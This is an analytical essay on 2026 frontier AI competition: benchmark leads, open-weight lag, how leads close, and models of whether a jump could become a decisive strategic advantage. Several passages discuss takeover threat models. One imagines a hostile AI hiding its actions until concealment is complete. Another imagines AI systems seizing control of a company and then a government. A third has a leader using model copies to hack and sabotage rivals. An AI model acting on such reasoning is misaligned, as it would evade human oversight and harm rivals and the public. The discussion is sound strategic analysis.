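Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that may have been a jump above trend, appeared in April 2026 and scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 162. By October two newer models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list these scores in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and the table combines them with Epoch AI's results for November.

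| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | ECI | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | – | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | – | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | 166 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | 169 | 171 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | 169 | 171 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | by 23 October | 168 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 13 October | 166 | – |
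| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 174 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | by 17 November | about level with Fable 5.2 | – |

Fable 5.1 held the lead for two days before GPT-6 Astra overtook it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave 166 points to Astra at its launch, 164 to Fable 5.1, and 162 to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI has since raised the scores for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra's lead lasted at most 67 days and ended with Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind had not been so close to the front since February.

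Astra came two days after Fable 5.1, but OpenAI had been developing it in parallel. The short interval shows that the companies were already close, and is little evidence of how long a surprised rival would need to catch up. A jump that only one company had expected would be a harder test of rivals' ability to close a lead.

Competition on price was just as close. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic priced its November models 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra also cost 20% less than its predecessor.

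Comparing scores from different versions of an index can easily suggest a lead, or a jump, that does not exist. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found many articles reporting that Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and on the version current in September the models tied at 53.

### Equal scores and unequal work

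Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but Epoch AI found a large difference when it gave them its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task, and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the October round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic pulled well ahead on this work in a few weeks.

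That round had only 11 tasks, all typical of one research organisation, and other tests give a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall, but put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes. A company can therefore lead in one valuable field and trail in another, which makes it harder for anyone to lead in all the fields needed for a decisive advantage.

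### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Open-weight models are useful for measuring catch-up times because outsiders can test them freely and know when they came out. For each model, Raschka counts the days from when a public proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the developer published the open-weight model's parameters. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

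This method measures only leads that have already been closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, about level with Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2 scored 368. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight developer will take to reach that score. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, before it published the parameters, and using that date gives a lag at launch of 52 days instead of 64.

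Using the ECI, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. A lead can seem larger in points than in months, since Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The best score rises in steps as new models are released, so a lag measured in months depends on the timing and size of those steps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level with 153.5. GPT-5, which scored 150.0, was by then more than eight months old.

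Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete. It uses data from METR, which times human experts on each task and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long

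Open models double theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the two Epoch AI estimates do not show the gap shrinking. Mozilla itself notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's figure as the gap between China and the United States. That is reasonable as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese and Chinese companies have no closed or unreleased models that are much better. In April 2026 this seemed to hold for public models, since Alibaba's proprietary Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on the ECI, slightly below Kimi K2.6.

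Catch-up times were longer in the early days of chatbots. According to SemiAnalysis, the first open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 then nearly matched GPT-4o seven months after GPT-4o's release, with a combined score of 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8–10 months behind on the eight with private questions. The most likely explanation is that some developers trained on the public questions or very similar material, which raised their models' scores more than their general ability. The private tests may also have covered harder skills. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew.

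Hong and colleagues say benchmark scores also diverge from performance on real work because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. In Epoch AI's October trial, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which closed models did best.

The lag also varies by field. Mantell and Stewart report that Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind on the cybersecurity index, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. This figure may matter more than the average in judging whether a lead could be decisive.

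A benchmark can also become too easy to distinguish the leading models. On launch day, Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. A rival that later scores 99% on these tests may have caught up, or it may still be far behind on problems that neither test contains.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

A small case from cryptography shows how fast one record can follow another when the method is public. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors, and researchers test this on a published list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, as Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. *New RSA number factored* describes the 862-bit factorisation that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced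 that day. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that both used their companies' AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips.

The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best known method is

work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

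By this formula, going from 829 to 862 bits multiplies the computation needed by about 2.6, and so does going from 862 to 896. The first step took six and a half years and the second took 16 days.

Cognition's advantage was brief because it depended on nothing secret: the software was open, several companies had access to capable agents, and both teams ran the work on idle machines. Weis may well have started before Lu's announcement, which would make this another case of parallel projects rather than a response to it.

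### How a lead closes

Just knowing that something is possible helps a rival catch up. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A developer that tries them one by one needs 11 months on average, while a rival that knows which one succeeded needs two. OpenAI gave away this kind of information with o1, when it published graphs showing that large-scale RL on reasoning was worth the money.

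Publication then saves competitors much of the remaining work. DeepSeek had described GRPO, the RL method behind R1, in early 2024, and its R1 paper gave other developers a recipe to test and improve. Companies publish for reasons such as recruitment and prestige, so even a valuable method may not stay secret for long. Developers still need good data, working software and enough chips to use a published method.

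People who move between companies bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the top of every index. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals to rebuild its AI effort. Its model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so its progress can't be credited to the new staff alone.

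A follower can also train on a leader's outputs. DeepSeek tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which scored 47% on AIME 2024 after RL alone. Training it instead on solutions written by R1 took less compute and gave a score of 72.6%. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. A leader can make such copying harder by hiding its model's raw reasoning, and can prevent it by never offering access to the model.

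Finally, a follower can wait for computation to become more plentiful. Let R be the leader's training computation divided by the follower's, and g the number of months in which the follower's computation doubles. Better methods have halved the computation needed for a given result about every 8.4 months, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, so

months to catch up ≈ log₂(R) / (1/8.4 + 1/g)

For a tenfold disadvantage and computation that doubles every year, this gives about 16 months.

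Some followers have been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. If better methods halve the computation needed every 8.4 months, they alone would take about two and a half years to make up the difference. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the benchmarks may overstate Kimi's ability. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the other ways of catching up saved Moonshot much computation.

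### What keeps a lead open

Secrecy protected o1's method for only about four months, but it may work better for data that no rival can collect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers could dominate an area of capability by running RL directly on feedback from their users. A rival could learn the method from a paper but still lack the millions of users who provide that feedback.

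Chips are another obstacle, especially for Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy the most advanced ones because of American export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a restricted version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and still matched o1 in mathematics. Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a place at the front either, since Amazon's best open-weight model trails Moonshot's by about three months. A shortage may hurt more once a model is finished, because a company that can run 10,000 copies has an advantage over one that can run only 1,000 copies of an equally good model.

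The least visible advantage is private use before release. OpenAI's staff worked with GPT-6 Astra before customers could. On 5 September 2026, two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

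One executive made this remark about some plans while promoting a new product, and it does not mean that OpenAI as a whole gained six months on its rivals. But the benefit was probably real. In a computer-use test by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, compared with about 75 minutes and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. While Astra was private, rivals that relied on buying OpenAI's models had only GPT-5.6 Sol.

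Private use also means that release dates understate the leader's position:

true lag = lag between releases + leader's private period − follower's private period

On 8 September, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It had used about 10,000 agents running on a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers in mid-November. If it was the same model or its equal, OpenAI had it at least ten weeks before customers did. Adding ten weeks to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days gives more than five months, minus the time Moonshot had kept its own model private.

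Outsiders don't know what unreleased results the leading companies have. In Lambert's podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had a specific private result that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence does. Denain added that internal teams might see early signs, such as unusually large gains in training efficiency, before these showed up in a finished model. Liberty asks whether a private lead could grow faster than the advances behind it spread, with each unreleased model helping to build the next.

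## When a jump would be decisive

A jump gives a lasting lead only if the leader pulls ahead faster than rivals can copy the advance. Several writers have argued for years about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about how AI will progress and partly because they disagree about how much a given lead would matter.

### A threshold of generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. Natural selection shaped it for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet it can also master physics, chemistry and metallurgy and build a nuclear power station. Chimpanzees have very similar brains and can do none of this. In a 2021 written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that evolution cannot have added many genes between the two species, so a fairly small change to a design can bring a huge range of abilities at once. If such a change exists for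 AI, the first developer to find it could leap ahead, and trends in earlier models would give no warning.

Yudkowsky accepts that every advance has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology can have less than 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and reached a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

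Self-improvement could make such a threshold very sharp. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. Two reactors with almost identical designs can behave very differently. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

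A small gain in ability could also change how an AI system behaves. A system with hostile aims that could conceal 95% of its actions would have reason to wait, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but it might act at once if it could conceal all of them.

These arguments show that smooth progress so far cannot rule out a threshold ahead, but they are weaker evidence that AI has one. Humans are the only known case of such generality, and the jumps that researchers have traced inside neural networks each improved a fairly narrow group of skills.

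### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The developer of the best system would therefore face rivals who already had systems nearly as good. Christiano's test of this view is whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

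The first useful system could be decisive only if investors had overlooked an enormous opportunity. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have spent half as much to train a less capable system that still transformed the economy, and profited from it in the meantime.

Christiano draws a different lesson from chimpanzees. He argues that evolution never selected them for economic usefulness, so their lack of it is weak evidence about what happens when engineers aim for usefulness. If generality is valuable, developers will build it in as early as they can, even if that is somewhat slower or more expensive, and the first general systems will be weak.

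He also expects jumps to be larger where few people have tried. DeepMind brought a large team and budget to Go, which had attracted little investment before. A company trying to do the same with general AI would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on that goal. By this reasoning, a decisive jump would most likely come from an idea that other developers have neglected, such as a technique that works only at large scale and so looks useless in small experiments.

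Christiano allows for one important exception. He thinks a very abrupt transition is likely if people have AI that could greatly speed up AI research but cannot or will not use it, and then suddenly change their minds.

Yudkowsky replies that earlier systems may make money without changing much. Regulation and slow institutions could keep them from transforming the economy while a laboratory prototype moves far beyond anything on sale. The close race between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 looks more like the crowded industry Christiano described, but it is not a strong test of Yudkowsky's view because neither company may have reached the threshold he has in mind.

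### The length of the lead and the speed of the transition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will probably finish before any other project starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it together. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. This argument applies whether or not progress is smooth.

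Christiano's own description of smooth progress shows why the comparison matters. In the debate, he suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, research speed would become infinite after 12 months. A formula that fits these numbers is

speed after t months = 12 / (12 − t)

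A rival on the same curve but three months behind has a speed of 12 / (15 − t). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's speed / rival's speed = 1 + lag / time left

Twelve months before the leader's curve would reach infinity, the leader is 1.25 times as fast as the rival. It is twice as fast with three months left and about five times as fast with three weeks left. The rival is never more than three months behind, and neither developer makes a jump. Physical limits would stop the curve before it reached infinity, so the largest gap in speed depends on how soon they stopped it.

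### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

Kokotajlo (2019) argued from history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual transition could still end with one project in control. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A country 30 years ahead of all the others could therefore have conquered them.

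Christiano said the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought technology projects often have leads of this length and that the leader in AI might keep one.

Kokotajlo argued that the leader could use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival had only the public discoveries and its own. He therefore did not need to assume that the leader would invent more than everyone else combined. Leaks could shorten the lead, but he doubted that they would speed up as much as AI research, because they depend on people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive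 advantage in a gradual transition.

One of his figures is too high, which favours the argument. In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he compares to 15–150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5–50 years. To match the 30 years he considered sufficient, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

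In early 2021 Kokotajlo himself identified a more serious mistake. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A leader with 100 secret ideas is one year ahead of a rival that finds 100 new ideas a year. If the leader's stock later doubles to 200 but the rival now finds 1,000 ideas a year, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks.

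Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

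He kept two parts of the argument: that a lead of about four months to three years would probably be decisive during a fast but gradual transition, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. He also thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. With so large a share, much less of its progress would come from advances that also benefit its competitors.

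A single project's small size is another difficulty. Kokotajlo's 30 years came from comparing the strongest countries with the rest of the world. A project that spends $1 billion a year would have to double about 17 times to match a world economy of $100 trillion. Christiano has said that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company gaining control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than war, possibly after its own AI systems had taken control of the company.

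### A model of leading and copying

A simple model with invented numbers shows when copying erases the lead from a jump and when the leader's faster research preserves it. L is the lead, measured in months of progress at the rivals' normal speed. In the model, a jump puts one developer six months ahead. Four months later, the rivals have copied everything the leader had right after the jump and added four months of their own progress.

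Each month of lead raises the leader's research speed by a fraction k, so it works 1 + kL times as fast as its rivals. Holding that speed constant for four months,

leader's new position = L + 4 × (1 + kL)

rivals' new position = L + 4

remaining lead = 4kL

Each round of copying therefore multiplies the lead by 4k:

| k | Leader's speed at first | Lead at the start | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
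|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 times | 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.9 times | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 3.1 times | 6 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 16.5 |

At k = 0.05, a developer six months ahead works 30% faster than anyone else, yet its lead shrinks to about a week within eight months. A lead from a larger jump would also shrink to a fifth of its size in the first round, for example from 12 months to 2.4. The lead grows only if k exceeds 0.25, meaning a developer six months ahead must do research more than 2.5 times as fast as its rivals.

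How much faster a company does research than it used to is a poor guide to k, because its rivals have AI tools too. Suppose the newest tools double the pace of research, and tools from six months earlier increase that pace by 50%. The leader is then 2/1.5 = 1.33 times as fast as a rival six months behind, and k is about 0.06.

Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Assumption | Lead after one round of copying, at k = 0.05 | Lead grows if k exceeds |
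|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.2 months | 0.25 |
| Leader's speed rises continuously between rounds | 1.3 months | 0.17 |
| Rivals can copy only half of the lead | 4.2 months | 0.125 |
| Copying takes 12 months | 3.6 months | 0.083 |
| New methods need three months of training before they speed up research | 0.3 months | 1 |

Secrecy helps the leader most, either by hiding part of the advance from rivals or by delaying when they can copy it. Training time does the most to limit the lead, because a better training method does not speed up research until the developer has trained a model with it. If the leader starts that training at the end of one four-month interval, it benefits only in the last month of the next. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 forecasters have added a delay of this kind to their model.

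The basic model may overestimate rivals' progress by assuming that all their own work adds to what they copy. Much of it might duplicate discoveries the leader has already made. If all of it did, the rivals would only reach the leader's position of four months earlier, and the lead would never disappear. At k = 0.05, the lead would settle at five months. This is close to the lag of the best open-weight models, though their developers also do original work.

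The model also lets the leader's speed rise without limit as its lead grows. If the easiest discoveries run out or experiments take a minimum amount of time, that speed may have a ceiling. A leader that can never work more than twice as fast as its rivals will never be more than four months ahead after a round of copying, however large k is. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in four months.

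### When AI does the research

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined the case in which k should be largest, a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without additional chips. This requires r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, to be greater than 1.

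Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But later discoveries are harder, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows.

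A value above 1 speeds up every developer whose research is automated, so it does not by itself keep anyone in front. The leader's advantage comes from having better software at a given moment. The same assumptions imply that a developer one doubling ahead improves its software 2^(1 − 1/r) times as fast as its rival. That is 12% faster if r is 1.2 and 41% faster if r is 2. If software efficiency doubles every D months, then for small leads

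k ≈ 0.69 × (1 − 1/r) / D

In the copying model, the lead grows when k times the copying time exceeds 1. The leader's software must therefore double about three times while rivals are copying if r is 2, and about nine times if r is 1.2. With a copying time of four months, that means doubling every six weeks in the first case and every two weeks in the second.

Such speeds may be within reach. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who put the current doubling time at about six months and suggest that automating AI research could make progress three to six times as fast. Software would then double every one to two months. If r were 2, that range would include the threshold. If r were 1.2, the leader would start well short of the threshold but might cross it later as the doublings became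 shorter.

This assumes that copying still takes four months when research is many times faster. If rivals' AI systems speed up copying by the same factor, the leader completes no more doublings during the copying time than it does today, and the threshold is never reached. The argument therefore depends heavily on Kokotajlo's claim that leaks and spying will not keep pace with research. That seems plausible for theft, which depends on people and access, but less so for reverse engineering, since AI agents could test thousands of guesses about how a rival's model works.

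Limited computing power could prevent the explosion altogether. In Cotra's square-root model of research, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would produce only 1.41 times as much research, and an explosion would require r to exceed 2.

Another problem is that some past software improvements would have been worth less if training runs had not also grown. In Davidson's invented example of a company that triples its training computation, about three-quarters of the year's gain, measured in doublings, is available without more chips. If the same share applied in general, an r of 1.2 estimated from past progress would fall to about 0.9 with fixed hardware, which is below the threshold.

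Even a successful explosion might therefore favour the developer with the most chips over the one with the best new idea. A rival with twice the computation could run twice as many copies of a slightly worse AI researcher and still have chips left for experiments.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma asks whether economic effects could make an early lead permanent. Sytsma's model has two blocs, which could be countries or alliances, and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, AI adoption, and hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if these gaps widen each other until the follower cannot restore the balance in any relevant time. This is a weaker condition than a decisive strategic advantage, since a bloc could be overwhelmingly rich without being able to conquer anyone.

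In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly. Imitation closes the technology gap at a rate p, and the follower catches up in its use of AI at a rate q. Against this, wider use produces data and experience that improve the leader's technology, with a strength β, and better technology encourages wider use, with a strength ρ. The gaps grow if

β × ρ > p × q

In one of Sytsma's examples, p and q are both 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly and does not improve itself.

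Hardware shortages can slow this process, but they can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from that use, and earn still more. The follower remains short of hardware because it has less income to spend.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The blocs converged in about 20% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer start mainly made the gap larger. With fast investment, the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month start and 62% with a 24-month start. The copying model behaves the same way, because feedback determines whether a lead grows and the initial jump determines only its size.

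These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology gap reinforces itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so in five-eighths of the runs, better AI was assumed to directly widen the gap. Those runs made up 96% of the ones that ended with a 100-fold difference. The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a guess that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would survive copying and other spillovers, but how much would survive is the question in dispute.

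Without self-improving technology, hardware reinvestment produced a 100-fold gap in 80 runs, while the loop between use and learning did so in only two. A lead can therefore become permanent in the model without an intelligence explosion, but this appears much harder than with one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it. Neither is certain, and a failure of control could leave the leader worse off than its rivals.

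Even with self-improving technology, reaching a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average, so economic growth alone would be a slow way to exploit a lead of a few months.

### What a leader could do in a few months

A developer with a short lead would have to rely mostly on things that already exist. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A company six months ahead could design a better factory, but its rivals would probably catch up before the factory produced anything. AI might speed up construction, but permits, specialised machines and power connections would still take time. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about vaccines, which can take a day to design but far longer to approve.

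A leader could act faster through software. It could run many copies of its best model to search for weaknesses in other companies' networks, and OpenAI's latest models have already broken into a difficult simulated network without help. The leader might then steal a rival's research, interfere with its training runs, or copy its models. These actions would directly hinder rivals' efforts to catch up, so they could prolong a temporary lead. But defenders can disconnect important machines and restore backups, and a company caught sabotaging its competitors would face action from its own government as well as theirs.

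Gaining power through persuasion and money is slower but less conspicuous. A company could use its lead to win contracts, buy scarce chips and influence officials, which is closer to the takeover Kokotajlo describes. Each step might be legal and look like ordinary business. The company could also earn money by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works.

A government with the same lead would have more options because it already has armed forces and intelligence agencies. An advance in cyberattacks or tracking hidden missiles might matter far more to a nuclear power than to a company. This is one reason to take Christiano's distinction between companies and major powers seriously.

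The first nuclear weapons suggest that even a huge jump may not be decisive. They increased explosive power by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and for four years only the United States had them, yet it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and it is doubtful that it could have stopped every other country from building them. But the United States did not try to take over, and a decisive advantage depends on what its holder could do, so the case does not prove that it lacked one.

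Unlike a stockpile of bombs, an AI system that can do research might help the leader extend the window. The leader's most valuable first use of a jump may therefore be further AI research. Whether the jump is decisive would then depend again on k and on how long others take to copy it.

### How rivals and governments might respond

Rivals would probably first try to copy the leader faster and move their computation to the approach that had worked. They might also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would work well, because AI progress depends heavily on small groups of talented people talking face to face, and a large coalition would leak its secrets to the leader. If progress depends more on computation than he thinks, a coalition would be more effective, because companies can pool chips more easily than they can merge research teams.

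Governments could restrict the leading company's supply of chips, take control of the company, or force it to share its methods. Any of these would be hard to arrange in a few months, and officials might not know about the jump until the company released a product. Taking control would end the company's advantage but might give the government a decisive one.

Sytsma tested two kinds of response by a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips and infrastructure and slows its research. Ecosystem containment restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years simulated:

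| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In the simulations, restricting the leader's markets did almost nothing when its technology improved itself. Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it started early, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. Sytsma therefore recommends watching how fast AI use and hardware investment are growing, and how much developers learn from that use, instead of waiting for a model to reach some level of ability. The simulations leave out retaliation and alliances, either of which could change the result.

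Kokotajlo points out that a project able to take over the world might choose not to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. But its rivals could not count on such restraint, and neither could the project itself if it did not fully control its own AI.
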